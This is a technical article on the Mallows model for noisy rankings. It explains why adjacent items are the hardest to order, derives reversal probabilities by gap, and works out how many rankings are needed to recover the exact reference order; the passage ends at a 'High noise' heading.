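# Mallows noise in rankings: why the true order of adjacent items is hard to recover

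## Rankings, a reference order and the Mallows model

The Mallows model is a probability distribution over rankings. Statisticians, social choice theorists and computer scientists use it to work out a single order when several people have ranked the same items differently. Suppose five people each read three answers to a medical question, a, b and c, and rank them from best to worst. Two write abc, and the other three write acb, bac and bca. A majority puts a above b, a above c and b above c, so abc looks like the natural summary. But a beats b by only three to two, so if one of those three people changed their mind, the majority would put b above a.

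How much to trust abc depends on why the lists differ. The Mallows model assumes that there is one unknown order, the reference ranking (also called the central or true ranking), and that each observed list is a noisy copy of it. Any order can be observed, but its probability falls exponentially with its distance from the reference.

### The distance and the formula

The usual measure of that size is the Kendall tau distance, the number of pairs of items that two rankings put in opposite orders. The distance between abc and bca is 2, because they disagree about a and b and about a and c, but agree about b and c. Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, also describe it as the smallest number of swaps of neighbouring items that turns one ranking into the other. For example, abc becomes bca in two swaps, by way of bac. With m items there are m(m −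 1)/2 pairs, so the distance runs from 0, for identical rankings, to m(m − 1)/2, for a ranking and its exact opposite. A reversal is a pair that an observed ranking puts in the opposite order to the reference, so the ranking's distance from the reference is its number of reversals.

Write π₀ for the reference ranking, π for an observed one and d(π, π₀) for the distance between them. The model is then

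P(π) = φ^d(π, π₀) / Z

The dispersion φ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the amount of noise. Each additional reversal multiplies the probability of a ranking by φ. At φ = 0, every observed ranking equals the reference. At φ = 1, all m! rankings are equally likely, so the data contain no information about the reference. Social choice theorists call this case impartial culture. Many papers write φ as e^(−β), so a large β means little noise.

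Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Summing φ^d over all m! rankings looks laborious, but the sum factorises:

Z = 1 × (1 + φ) × (1 + φ + φ²) × … × (1 + φ + … + φ^(m−1))

The normalizing constant is the product, over i from 1 to m, of the sums 1 + φ + … + φ^(i−1). It depends on m and φ but not on π₀, so it is the same whichever order is the true one.

For three items with reference abc and φ = 0.5, Z is 1 × 1.5 × 1.75 = 2.625, and the whole distribution fits in a small table.

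| Ranking | Reversals | Weight φ^d | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 0 | 1 | 0.381 |
| acb | 1 | 0.5 | 0.190 |
| bac | 1 | 0.5 | 0.190 |
| bca | 2 | 0.25 | 0.095 |
| cab | 2 | 0.25 | 0.095 |
| cba | 3 | 0.125 | 0.048 |

The reference ranking, abc, is the most probable single outcome, but about 62 per cent of draws differ from it. The most likely wrong rankings are acb and bac, which each swap two adjacent items, meaning items next to each other in the reference ranking.

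The probabilities of n independent rankings multiply, so the probability of the whole set is φ raised to the total distance between the observed rankings and the reference, divided by Z^n. Since Z^n is the same for every candidate reference, the most likely reference is the order with the smallest total distance to the data. The Kemeny rule selects this same order. For the five readers of the medical answers, the total distance is 4 from abc and 5 from bac. At φ = 0.5, their rankings are therefore only twice as probable under abc as under bac, which is weak evidence for placing a above b.

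### Two ways to generate a ranking

One account of how a person might produce a Mallows ranking goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. A judge compares every pair of items separately and gets each comparison right with the same probability p, greater than one half, independently of the rest. If the answers form a ranking, the judge reports it. If they contain a cycle, such as a over b, b over c and c over a, the judge discards them all and starts again.

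This yields the Mallows model, as a short calculation shows. Let M = m(m − 1)/2 be the number of pairs. A particular ranking with d reversals requires M − d correct comparisons and d wrong ones, which has probability p^(M−d) × (1 − p)^d, or p^M × ((1 − p)/p)^d. The factor p^M and the correction for the restarts are the same for all rankings, so the probability of a ranking is proportional to φ^d, where φ = (1 − p)/p, or equivalently p = 1/(1 + φ). A dispersion of 0.5 thus corresponds to a judge who gets two comparisons in three right.

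The parameter p describes a comparison made on its own. Marden (2017), in *Notes on Statistical Models for Ranking Data*, warns against reading p in models of this kind as the chance that a pair ends up in the right order in the finished ranking, because the restarts change the odds. In the table above, a stands above b with probability 0.667, which equals p, and the same holds for b and c. But a stands above c with probability 0.762. A judge who gets a–b and b–c right and a–c wrong has produced a cycle and must begin again, so many of the mistakes about a and c never reach the final list. Restarts don't remove mistakes about adjacent items in this way, and their protection grows with the gap, the difference between two items' positions in the reference ranking.

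The process is impractical to run on a computer for more than a handful of items. The chance that a full set of comparisons contains no cycle is p^M × Z. At φ = 0.5, this is 7/9 for three items and about one in 280,000 for ten.

Repeated insertion avoids the waste by taking the items in reference order and inserting each one somewhere in the list built so far. The i-th item goes into position j, counted from the top, with probability φ^(i−j) / (1 + φ + … + φ^(i−1)). The most likely position is the bottom of the current list, which agrees with the reference order, and each step up multiplies the probability by φ.

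In the three-item example, insertion starts with a. Then b goes below a with probability 2/3 and above it with probability 1/3. Finally, c goes at the bottom with probability 4/7, in the middle with probability 2/7 and at the top with probability 1/7. The ranking abc therefore has probability 2/3 × 4/7 = 0.381, and bca has probability 1/3 × 2/7 = 0.095, as in the table.

In the general proof, when the i-th item enters at position j, it goes above i − j items that should be above it, which creates i − j reversals. Later insertions never change the relative order of items already in the list, so the reversals add up to the Kendall tau distance d and the numerators multiply to φ^d. The denominators do not depend on where the items land, and their product is Z, which is why the constant factorises.

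Doignon, Pekeč and Regenwetter introduced the procedure under that name in *The Repeated Insertion Model for Rankings* (2004). They were studying how people choose subsets of options, as in approval voting, and showed that the procedure includes the Mallows model as a special case. Lu and Boutilier calculated in *Effective Sampling and Learning for Mallows Models with Pairwise-Preference Data* (2014) that the procedure's expected running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of items unless φ is close to 1. The procedure is still a standard way to make synthetic data, and *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026) uses it in its experiments.

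### From Condorcet to Young

In his *Essay* of 1785, Condorcet asked which voting rule is most likely to give the right answer when voters sometimes misjudge, and he ran into trouble as soon as there were three options. Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, works through one of Condorcet's examples. Sixty voters prefer a to b by 33 to 27, b to c by 42 to 18, and c to a by 35 to 25. These pairwise majorities form a cycle, so no ranking agrees with all three.

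Condorcet's solution was to ask how probable these votes would be under each possible true ranking. If abc is true, then 33 + 42 + 25 = 100 of the 180 pairwise judgements are correct. If bca is true, 104 are correct, the most for any order. The votes are therefore (p/(1 − p))^4 times as probable under bca as under abc, a factor of 16 if voters are right two times in three. The order bca agrees with the two larger majorities and reverses the smallest, the 33 to 27 for a over b. In Young's judgement, Condorcet seems to have become confused about the case of more than three options, and he did not reach the correct solution.

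The model reappeared in the twentieth century in the statistics of paired comparisons. Marden traces the idea of repeating all comparisons until they are consistent to the statistician Bernard Babington Smith in 1950, though he says it only "allegedly" appears there. That version has a separate probability for every pair of items, which soon becomes unmanageable. In 1957 Colin Mallows reduced the number of parameters. In one of his simplified versions, the probability of a correct comparison depends on how far apart the two items are in the reference order. The version that now carries his name uses a single probability p for all pairs, so in one isolated comparison, telling the best item from the second best is exactly as hard as telling the best from the worst. That is a strong assumption about people. In *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational*, Elkind and Shah call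 the model somewhat unrealistic but note the appeal of controlling all the noise with one number.

Two years after Mallows, John Kemeny proposed the ranking with the smallest total distance to the voters' rankings as a good compromise, but he did not base it on a theory of error. In *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, Young (1988) returned to the *Essay* and argued that Condorcet had found a statistically correct rule for the most likely ranking. Young extended that rule to any number of options, and the extended rule selects the same order as Kemeny's. Lu and Boutilier later explained that Condorcet's account of error, for any number of items, is the Mallows model.

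### What the reference ranking stands for

Condorcet and Kemeny arrived at the same calculation but had opposite ideas of what it estimates. Condorcet believed that some options really are better than others, so a voter who reverses a pair has made a mistake. Young calls this the rationalist position and thinks it fits more decisions than modern economists tend to allow. For example, members of a central bank's board may agree that they want growth but disagree about whether a lower interest rate will bring it. On the relativist position, which dominated twentieth-century social choice theory, people differ because they value different things, so the reference ranking is a centre of opinion and a reversal is a difference of taste.

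Lu and Boutilier contrast two cases. Users who search the web for the symptoms of norovirus will largely agree on which pages are informative, so it is reasonable to look for an objective order. When a group of friends chooses a restaurant, there is no correct order of restaurants to discover.

The formula is the same under both readings, but they can fail in different ways. If the reference is meant to be the true order, the judges' errors have to scatter around it. If the judges share a misconception, their rankings centre on the wrong order, and collecting more of them only makes that order look more certain. There may also be no true ranking. Elkind and Shah point out that when people compare options on several qualities at once, the correct comparisons can form a cycle. If the reference is a centre of opinion, there may be more than one such centre. An order halfway between two camps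 describes a divided population poorly. For such populations, Lu and Boutilier fit a mixture of Mallows models, each with its own reference ranking and dispersion.

### Exact and approximate recovery

On either reading, an estimate can be judged by two standards. Exact recovery means that the estimate puts every pair of items in the reference order. Approximate recovery means that the estimate is close to the reference ranking by some stated measure, though some pairs may be in the wrong order. Even the smallest possible error, a single swap of adjacent items, rules out exact recovery.

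The two standards give very different results for longer lists. If one observed ranking of ten items at φ = 0.5 serves as the estimate, it reverses about 7.3 of the 45 pairs on average, so it has 84 per cent of them right. The probability that it matches the reference exactly is 1/Z = 1/296, or about 0.3 per cent.

As the number of rankings n grows, the order with the smallest total distance to them converges to the reference order. Any other order has at least one neighbouring pair the wrong way round, and swapping that pair lowers the expected distance to a new observation. Repeating such swaps leads to the reference, so it is the only order with the smallest expected distance. *Mallows Model with Learned Distance Metrics* (2025) uses a similar argument for a version of the model that also estimates the distance measure from the data.

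Such a limit does not show how large n has to be. Caragiannis and colleagues therefore fix an acceptable failure probability, ε, and ask how many rankings a rule needs to return the whole reference order with probability at least 1 − ε. In *Optimal Learning for Mallows Block Model*, Busa-Fekete, Fotakis and colleagues (2019) combine the two standards by requiring the estimated ranking to equal the true one but allowing a small error in the dispersion, a continuous quantity that no finite sample can be expected to determine exactly.

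## How the chance of a reversal depends on the gap between two items

The Mallows formula gives the probability of a complete ranking. The probability that two particular items come out in the right order is the sum of the probabilities of all the rankings that place them correctly, and with ten items there are 1,814,400 such rankings. For items that are adjacent in the true order, grouping the rankings into pairs gives the answer without computing the sum.

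### Adjacent items

Suppose a comes immediately before b in the reference ranking, and we swap the two in any observed ranking that has a above b, leaving every other item in place. With reference abcd, for example, adcb becomes bdca. The first ranking has three reversals (b–c, b–d and c–d) and the second has four (a–b, a–c, a–d and c–d). The swap reverses the pair a–b, and the two reversals that involved b now involve a instead.

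Swapping a and b out of their reference order always raises the count of misordered pairs by exactly one. Because a and b are adjacent in the reference, any third item belongs either above both or below both. If the observed ranking places it between them, it is on the wrong side of one before the swap and the other after, so it adds the same amount to the count either way. If it is above both or below both, the swap doesn't change its order relative to either, so the increase comes only from the pair a–b.

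An additional reversal multiplies a ranking's probability by φ. The exchange therefore divides all rankings into couples, and in each couple the ranking with b above a is φ times as probable as its partner. Adding up over the couples, the probability of b above a is φ times the probability of a above b. The two must sum to 1, so

P(a above b) = 1/(1 + φ)

and the probability of a reversal is φ/(1 + φ). *Learning Mixed Membership Mallows Models from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) states the same exact value for items next to each other in the reference. The pair's margin, meaning the probability of the correct order minus the probability of a reversal, is (1 − φ)/(1 + φ). At φ = 0.5, adjacent items come out right two times in three and the margin is 0.333. At φ = 0.9 they come out right with probability 0.526, and the margin shrinks to 0.053.

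The chance of reversing an adjacent pair does not depend on the pair's position, so the first and second items are as hard to tell apart as the nineteenth and twentieth. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) points out that the model does not depend on the candidates' underlying values either, unlike models in which differences in quality set the error rate. Two nearly identical answers are therefore as likely to be reversed as two very different ones, provided that each pair is adjacent in the true order.

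### Exchanging items that are further apart

If the reference ranking is abc, exchanging a and c in abc gives cba and raises the number of reversals from zero to three. The exchange reverses the order of a and c, and also the order of b relative to each of them, because b was between them. Exchanging a and c in acb gives cab and adds only one reversal, because b was not between them.

Exchanging two correctly ordered items adds one reversal for the pair itself and two more for every item that lies between them in both the reference and the observed ranking. Two items with gap k have k − 1 items between them in the reference, so the increase is an odd number from 1 to 2k − 1. If the exchange adds three reversals, the ranking with the pair in the wrong order is φ³ times as probable as the one with the pair in the correct order, compared with φ times for an adjacent pair.

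The increase is never less than one, so no pair is harder to order than an adjacent pair. Caragiannis and colleagues use this to prove that every margin is at least (1 − φ)/(1 + φ), however long the list. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018), a survey of methods that learn from pairwise comparisons, gives the same result as a range that no pairwise probability can fall in, between φ/(1 + φ) and 1/(1 + φ). At φ = 0.5, that range runs from one third to two thirds. In *Learning Mixtures of Permutations*, Mao and Wu (2022) use a simpler but slightly weaker lower bound on the probability of the correct order, 1/2 + (1 − φ)/4. At φ = 0.5 this bound is 0.625, while the true minimum is 0.667.

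### Why only the gap counts

Repeated insertion never changes the relative order of items already in the list, so stopping it early leaves a Mallows ranking of the items inserted so far, with the same φ. Items lower in the reference ranking therefore don't affect the relative order of those above them.

Insertion also works from the bottom up, because turning the reference and every ranking upside down leaves the number of reversals unchanged. So neither the items above an unbroken stretch of the reference nor those below it affect the order within it, and that order follows a Mallows model with the same φ. Bhatnagar and Peled (2013) prove this as a corollary in *Lengths of Monotone Subsequences in a Mallows Permutation*. A pair with gap k therefore behaves like the first and last items of a list of k + 1, however long the full list is.

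This holds when the extra items are added at either end of the reference ranking. Adding an item between two neighbours increases their gap from 1 to 2, which at φ = 0.5 raises the probability that they appear in the correct order from 0.667 to 0.762.

### The formula for any gap

Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy (2024), in *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives*, derive the exact probability from the insertion procedure. Consider the first item in the reference and the item k places below it. Just before the lower item is inserted, the list holds k items, and the first item is at position i with probability φ^(i−1) / (1 + φ + … + φ^(k−1)). The lower item is then inserted below it with probability (1 + φ + … + φ^(k−i)) / (1 + φ + … + φ^k). Multiplying the two and summing over all positions i gives the probability that the items keep their reference order,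 and one minus this sum is the probability of a reversal.

Items a and c have a gap of 2 when the true order is a, b, c. A Mallows ranking of the three can be generated by inserting them one at a time in that order. At φ = 0.5, the list after inserting b is ab with probability 2/3 and ba with probability 1/3. Item c then goes below a with probability 6/7 if the list is ab and 4/7 if it is ba. The ranking therefore keeps a above c with probability 12/21 + 4/21 = 16/21, or 0.762, and reverses them with probability 5/21, or 0.238.

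In the general sum, the power φ^0 appears once in the numerator, φ^1 twice, φ² three times and so on:

P(correct) = (1 + 2φ + 3φ² + … + kφ^(k−1)) / [(1 + φ + … + φ^(k−1)) × (1 + φ + … + φ^k)]

*Minimizing Time-to-Rank* (2019) gives the formula in this form and credits it to Mallows's paper of 1957. Summing the series for φ < 1 produces the more common version:

P(correct) = (k + 1)/(1 − φ^(k+1)) − k/(1 − φ^k)

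For k = 1, both versions reduce to 1/(1 + φ). The first version also works at φ = 1, where all rankings are equally likely and it correctly gives one half for every gap.

Notation varies between papers. Boehmer and colleagues use k for the gap plus one, and *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) writes exp(−φ) where most papers write φ, so its φ = 0.5 corresponds to a dispersion of 0.607 here. *MallowsPO* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses the formula in language-model training as the probability that a person prefers one answer to another.

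| Gap | P(correct), φ = 0.5 | P(correct), φ = 0.7 | P(correct), φ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.588 | 0.526 |
| 2 | 0.762 | 0.645 | 0.544 |
| 3 | 0.838 | 0.698 | 0.561 |
| 5 | 0.934 | 0.790 | 0.596 |
| 10 | 0.996 | 0.931 | 0.677 |

At φ = 0.5, the chance of a reversal falls quickly as the gap in the reference ranking grows, and items ten places apart change order only about once in 230 rankings. At φ = 0.9, each extra place at first lowers the chance by less than two percentage points, and items ten places apart are only slightly less likely to be reversed than adjacent items at φ = 0.5.

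Each further place of separation eventually makes less difference, because for large gaps the chance of a reversal shrinks roughly in proportion to kφ^k. The dueling-bandits survey concludes from this that it is easier to order two items by comparing them directly than by comparing each with a third. Suppose φ is 0.5, b and c are adjacent in the true order, and z lies eleven places below b and ten below c. Then b ranks above z with probability 0.998, and c ranks above z with probability 0.996. These probabilities are almost the same, whereas in a direct comparison b ranks above c two times in three.

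### What Condorcet's restarts do

Condorcet's procedure, in which the judge starts over whenever the pairwise answers form a cycle, makes reversals of distant pairs less likely but leaves the chance of ordering an adjacent pair correctly at p = 1/(1 + φ). For example, suppose the reference order is abc and each comparison is right with probability p = 2/3. If the judge gets a–b right, the answers form a cycle only when b–c is also right and a–c is wrong, which has probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9. If the judge gets a–b wrong, the answers form a cycle only when a–c is right and b–c is wrong, which also has probability 2/9. The judge therefore discards right and wrong answers about a–b at the same rate, so two thirds of the remaining answers about a–b are still right.

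The pair a–c is more likely to end up in the right order than an adjacent pair. If the judge's answer about a–c is right, a cycle requires both other answers to be wrong, which has probability 1/9. If it is wrong, a cycle requires both other answers to be right, which has probability 4/9. Wrong answers about a–c are therefore four times as likely to trigger a restart, which raises the share of right ones from 2/3 to 16/21 (0.762 in the table). Each additional item between the two in the reference order gives a wrong answer another way to cause a cycle, whereas adjacent items have none between them.

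### One ranking of twenty items

A list of 20 items has 190 pairs: 19 with gap 1, 18 with gap 2, and so on down to a single pair with gap 19. At φ = 0.5, the reversal probabilities of these pairs add up to about 17.3, which is the average number of reversals in one observed ranking.

| Gap | Pairs | Chance of a reversal | Expected reversals | Share of all reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 0.333 | 6.3 | 37% |
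| 2 | 18 | 0.238 | 4.3 | 25% |
| 3 | 17 | 0.162 | 2.8 | 16% |
| 4 | 16 | 0.105 | 1.7 | 10% |
| 5 | 15 | 0.066 | 1.0 | 6% |
| 6 to 19 | 105 | 0.012 on average | 1.2 | 7% |

Adjacent pairs are 10 per cent of all pairs but account for about 37 per cent of the reversals. More than half of the pairs have a gap of six or more, and these account for only about 7 per cent. Reversals are less concentrated in adjacent pairs when the noise is higher. At φ = 0.9, the same list has about 71 reversals, and only 13 per cent of them are in adjacent pairs, because pairs at every distance are then unreliable.

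A ranking equals the reference exactly when all 19 adjacent pairs are in the right order, because their order determines the whole ranking. At φ = 0.5 this happens about once in 300,000 draws. If the 19 comparisons were independent, each right two times in three, they would all be right about once in 2,200 draws, so multiplying the pairwise probabilities greatly overestimates the chance.

This is because neighbouring pairs share an item, so getting one pair right makes the next less likely to be right. In the three-item example, b–c is right with probability 4/7 when a–b is right, but 6/7 when a–b is wrong. When b is ranked above a, it is high in the ranking and so likely to be above c too. Bhatnagar and Peled show that there is no such dependence between stretches of the reference that do not overlap. For example, the order of the first and second items is independent of the order of the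 third and fourth.

Busa-Fekete and colleagues explain that the total number of reversals is the sum of one independent count per item, the number of better items ranked below it. Each count has a mean below φ/(1 − φ), which is 1 at φ = 0.5, so the expected total grows roughly in proportion to the number of items. The number of pairs grows much faster, so the share of pairs that are reversed falls as items are added. At φ = 0.5, the expected share is 16 per cent for 10 items, 9 per cent for 20 and 2 per cent for 100.

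Real rankings do not seem to become more accurate in this way as lists get longer. Boehmer and colleagues examined media rankings of American college football teams, daily Spotify charts and Tour de France stage results, and in all three a measure of overall disagreement stayed roughly constant as the number of ranked items changed. For the Spotify charts, the estimated φ was around 0.6 with 50 to 60 songs and around 0.8 with 160, which lowers the chance of ordering adjacent songs correctly from 0.625 to 0.556. The pairwise table is exact for a given φ, but a φ estimated from a short list may be too small for a longer one, where neighbours can be closer in quality.

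### How far one item strays

Bhatnagar and Peled proved bounds on how far a single item lands from its reference position, and these hold for every item in a list of any length. The probability that an item moves t or more places, up or down, is at most 2φ^t. Its average displacement is at most 2φ/(1 − φ) places.

The first bound follows from the insertion procedure. An item rises when it is inserted above better items, and the chance that it is inserted above at least t of them is at most φ^t. Later insertions can only push it down, so it can finish t places too high only if it was inserted above at least t better items. Inserting the items from worst to best gives the same bound for items that finish too low, and adding the two bounds gives 2φ^t.

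At φ = 0.5, an item lands at most two places from its true position on average. The chance that it is off by five or more places is at most 6 per cent, and by ten or more, at most 0.2 per cent. A ranking can therefore put nearly every item close to its true position and still have many adjacent pairs in the wrong order. At φ = 0.9, the bound on the average is 18 places, which is almost no restriction in a list of 20.

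Bhatnagar and Peled also give a lower bound of φ^(2t−1)/2 for moderate t. For 20 items at φ = 0.5, the two bounds put the chance that an item moves three or more places between 1.6 and 25 per cent. For the top item, the exact chance, calculated from its position probabilities, is 12.5 per cent, and the item stays in first place about half the time.

The chance that any of the m items moves t or more places is at most 2mφ^t. This follows from adding the upper bound over all the items, a step that *Classical patterns in Mallows permutations* (2024) uses in its proofs. At φ = 0.5, the chance that some item in a list of 20 moves ten or more places is below 4 per cent. In a list of 1,000, the distance only has to rise to 16 places for the chance to stay below 4 per cent. *The two-sided infinite extension of the Mallows model for random permutations* (2011) finds similar behaviour in an infinite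 version of the model, where the largest displacements grow no faster than the logarithm, to base 1/φ, of an item's position. The paper conjectures that this is the true rate.

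## How many rankings it takes to recover the exact order

At φ = 0.5, a single ranking of 20 items matches the reference about once in 300,000 draws. Combining rankings helps because independent errors tend to cancel. The wrong orders that are hardest to rule out differ from the reference by one swap of adjacent items. The number of rankings needed therefore depends mainly on how much information each ranking gives about an adjacent pair, and on how many such pairs must all be in the correct order.

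### What one ranking reveals about an adjacent pair

Suppose a stands immediately above b in the reference, and compare the reference with a rival order that is identical except that a and b have changed places. The two orders agree about every other pair. An observed ranking with a above b, which counts as a vote for a, is therefore one reversal closer to the reference than to the rival. A vote for b is one reversal closer to the rival. Each reversal costs a factor of φ, and Z is the same for both orders, so

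P(rankings if the reference is true) / P(rankings if the rival is true) = (1/φ)^(votes for a − votes for b)

Statisticians call this quantity the likelihood ratio. At φ = 0.5, it doubles with every vote in a's lead. If 25 rankings split 15 to 10 in favor of a, they are 32 times as probable under the reference as under the rival. If they split 13 to 12, the ratio is 2. It is also 2 if 1,005 rankings split 503 to 502, because the ratio depends only on the size of the lead.

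Only whether each judge put a above b helps decide between these two orders. Where the two items appear in the ranking, how far apart they are, and how the judge ordered the other items make no difference. A full ranking of 20 items therefore gives one noisy bit of evidence about the pair, no more than a comparison of a and b alone.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much that bit is worth. For two distributions P and Q, it is the average of ln(P/Q) when the data come from P:

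D(P‖Q) = sum over all rankings π of P(π) × ln(P(π)/Q(π))

Here the logarithm is ln(1/φ) when the ranking has the pair in the right order, which happens with probability 1/(1 + φ), and −ln(1/φ) when it has the pair reversed. The average is ln(1/φ) × (1 − φ)/(1 + φ), where the second factor is the difference between the probabilities of the two orders. This average is 0.231 at φ = 0.5 and 0.0055 at φ = 0.9, so one ranking at φ = 0.5 provides as much evidence about an adjacent pair as roughly 42 rankings at φ = 0.9.

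### A ceiling on exact recovery

A list of 20 items contains ten adjacent pairs that share no items: the first and second, the third and fourth, and so on to the 19th and 20th. Bhatnagar and Peled showed that errors in these pairs are independent. Exchanging the third and fourth items, for example, wherever they stand in an observed ranking, leaves the order within the other nine pairs unchanged and, as for any adjacent pair, changes the number of reversals by exactly one. So whatever happens in the other pairs, the third and fourth items come out in the right order with probability 1/(1 + φ).

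Now give an estimation method more help than it would ever have in practice, by revealing everything about the reference except the order within each of the ten pairs. That leaves 2^10 = 1,024 candidates. The likelihood of each is a product of ten factors, one per pair, so the method can do no better than follow the majority in each pair and toss a coin when the votes tie. Let e be the chance that this gets one pair wrong. For an even number of items m, the chance that all m/2 pairs come out right is

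(1 − e)^(m/2)

A method without the hint cannot do better on average over these candidates, though it may do better on some of them. For instance, a rule that ignores the data and always returns abc… is right whenever that is the true order. But no method can guarantee a higher chance of exact recovery for every possible true order.

With 25 rankings at φ = 0.5, the majority gets an adjacent pair wrong if 13 or more of the rankings reverse it, which has probability 0.0415. The chance that the majority puts all 20 items in the right order is then at most 0.9585^10, or about 65 per cent. This limit accounts for only ten non-overlapping adjacent pairs. The actual chance is lower because the majority can also get the other nine wrong, such as the second and third items.

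### How many rankings are enough

Caragiannis and colleagues ask when the majorities are reliable enough to recover the true order. If the majority is right about every pair, the majorities cannot form a cycle, and together they give the true order. Any rule that returns the majority order whenever there is one, as the Kemeny rule does, will then recover it.

To bound the chance of failure, score each ranking +1 if it has a given pair in the right order and −1 if it has the pair reversed. The expected total over n rankings is nδ, where δ is the margin, and the majority fails only if the actual total is zero or less. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often a sum of independent quantities falls that far below its expected value. In the form that Chierichetti, Dasgupta and colleagues (2014), in *On Reconstructing a Hidden Permutation*, use, the chance of falling short by λ is at most exp(−2λ²/S),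 where S adds up the squared widths of the ranges in which the quantities lie. A score of −1 or +1 has a range of width 2, so S = 4n. With λ = nδ, the bound is

P(majority wrong) ≤ exp(−nδ²/2)

Every pair has a margin of at least (1 − φ)/(1 + φ), so the same bound covers all of them. The union bound does the rest: the chance that at least one majority is wrong is no greater than the sum of the separate chances, whether or not they are independent. With m(m − 1)/2 pairs, failure has probability at most m(m − 1)/2 × exp(−nδ²/2). Setting this equal to the acceptable failure probability ε and solving for n gives

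n = (2/δ²) × ln(m(m − 1)/(2ε))

For a fixed φ, the number of rankings needed grows in proportion to ln(m/ε). For 20 items at φ = 0.5 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the margin is 1/3 and the formula gives 18 × ln(3,800), which rounds up to 149 rankings.

Caragiannis and colleagues print the exponent as 2δ²n, which is four times too large for votes scored this way. For a single pair at φ = 0.5 with 25 rankings, their bound on the chance of a wrong majority, which includes an extra factor of 2, is 0.8 per cent, but the exact chance is 4.15 per cent. With the printed exponent, 41 rankings would appear to be enough for 20 items, but the chance of recovering the exact order from 41 rankings is at most 87 per cent. Busa-Fekete and colleagues repeat the same exponent in their proof. The error changes only the constant in front of the logarithm in each result, but a study planned with the printed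 formula would collect about a quarter of the rankings that a correct Hoeffding bound requires.

The corrected figure of 149 rankings is sufficient but much higher than necessary. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any quantities in the given range, so it overstates the risk for this one. With 67 rankings, it bounds the chance of a wrong majority for an adjacent pair at 2.4 per cent, ten times the exact value of 0.24 per cent. The union bound then treats all 190 pairs as if they were as hard as the 19 adjacent ones, which overstates the risk by almost another factor of ten. At φ = 0.5, each factor of ten adds about 41 rankings to the requirement.

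Adding up the exact binomial error probabilities for all 190 pairs, each with the margin for its gap, avoids both losses. The last column of this table gives the resulting lower bound on the success rate of pairwise majorities.

| Rankings | One adjacent majority wrong | Ceiling for any method | Guaranteed by pairwise majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21% | 9% | no guarantee |
| 25 | 4.2% | 65% | 17% |
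| 41 | 1.4% | 87% | 74% |
| 57 | 0.46% | 95% | 91% |
| 67 | 0.24% | 98% | 95% |

The success rate of the best method lies between the last two columns, which are far apart at 25 rankings but close by 57. Almost all the remaining risk comes from adjacent pairs. At 25 rankings, the expected number of wrong majorities is 0.83, of which adjacent pairs contribute 0.79 and pairs with gap 2 contribute 0.04.

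### Why no rule can escape the logarithm

Caragiannis and colleagues also prove a lower bound that applies to every rule, including randomized ones. A reference with m items has m − 1 neighbours that differ from it by one adjacent swap. Replacing a neighbour with the reference changes the number of reversals in each observed ranking by at most one, so any set of n rankings is at least φ^n times as probable under the reference as under the neighbour.

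Now suppose that a rule returns the true order with probability at least 1 − ε, whichever order is true. When a given neighbour is true, the rule must return it with probability at least 1 − ε. When the reference is true, it must therefore return that neighbour, wrongly, with probability at least φ^n × (1 − ε). There are m − 1 such mistakes and their total probability cannot exceed ε, so

φ^n × (m − 1) × (1 − ε) ≤ ε

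Solving for n gives a lower bound of ln((m − 1)(1 − ε)/ε) / ln(1/φ) rankings, which again grows as ln(m/ε). In the example with 20 items, the bound is 8.5, so at least 9 rankings are necessary.

The number is low because the factor φ^n belongs to the most misleading data possible, in which all n rankings reverse the same pair, and that almost never happens. The ceiling from disjoint pairs accounts for the usual scatter of votes and gives a much higher figure. For a 95 per cent chance of getting all ten pairs right, e has to be about 0.0051 or less. That requires about 53 rankings by the normal approximation to the vote count, or 57 by the exact binomial probabilities.

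| Calculation for 20 items, φ = 0.5, 5% failure | Rankings | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound of Caragiannis and colleagues | 9 | necessary |
| Ceiling from ten disjoint pairs | 57 (about 53 by normal approximation) | necessary |
| Exact errors added over all pairs | 67 | sufficient |
| Hoeffding's inequality and union bound | 149 | sufficient |

The number of rankings needed in this example therefore lies between 57 and 67. For 200 items instead of 20, the same two calculations give a range from 93 to 103, so 180 more items require about 36 more rankings. Keeping the original 20 items but cutting the acceptable chance of failure from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent gives the same range, because the number of rankings grows with ln(m/ε). Even a short list needs a few dozen rankings, but after that, a much longer list or a much smaller chance of failure requires relatively few more.

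Going from 20 to 200 items requires few extra rankings if φ stays at 0.5, but each judge has to order all 200 items. The football, music and cycling data of Boehmer and colleagues give reason to doubt that φ stays at 0.5 as the list grows.

Busa-Fekete and colleagues derive the logarithm from the amount of information in each ranking. They take φ = 0.5 and about m/2 possible references, each made by swapping a different one of the disjoint adjacent pairs. Any two of these references differ in two pairs, so the KL divergence between their distributions is 2 × 0.231 = 0.462 per ranking. (Their proof needs only an upper limit and uses the cruder value 2 ln 2, or 1.39.) Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies that reliably identifying one of L candidates requires a total divergence, summed over all the rankings, comparable to ln L. Here L is about m/2, so the number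 of rankings must grow at least as fast as ln m. They use this to show the slightly stronger result that fewer rankings are not enough even to approximate the whole distribution, because distributions with different references assign clearly different probabilities to some events.

Comparing complete orders instead of pairs can give a far weaker guarantee. *Mallows Model with Learned Distance Metrics*, which measures distance by how far items move, bounds the chance of choosing the wrong reference order from n rankings of m items by m! × exp(−n/(3m⁴)). For 20 items and a 5 per cent failure chance, this bound requires nearly 22 million rankings. It also cannot hold at every noise level as stated, because it contains no noise parameter, and the number of rankings needed grows without limit as they approach uniform randomness.

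All these counts assume that every judge ranks every item. If judges see only some of the items, the number of rankings needed depends on how often each pair appears together. For n items, *Aggregating Incomplete and Noisy Rankings* (2020) derives its lower bound from n/4 pairs that each appear together in only a few rankings.

### High noise

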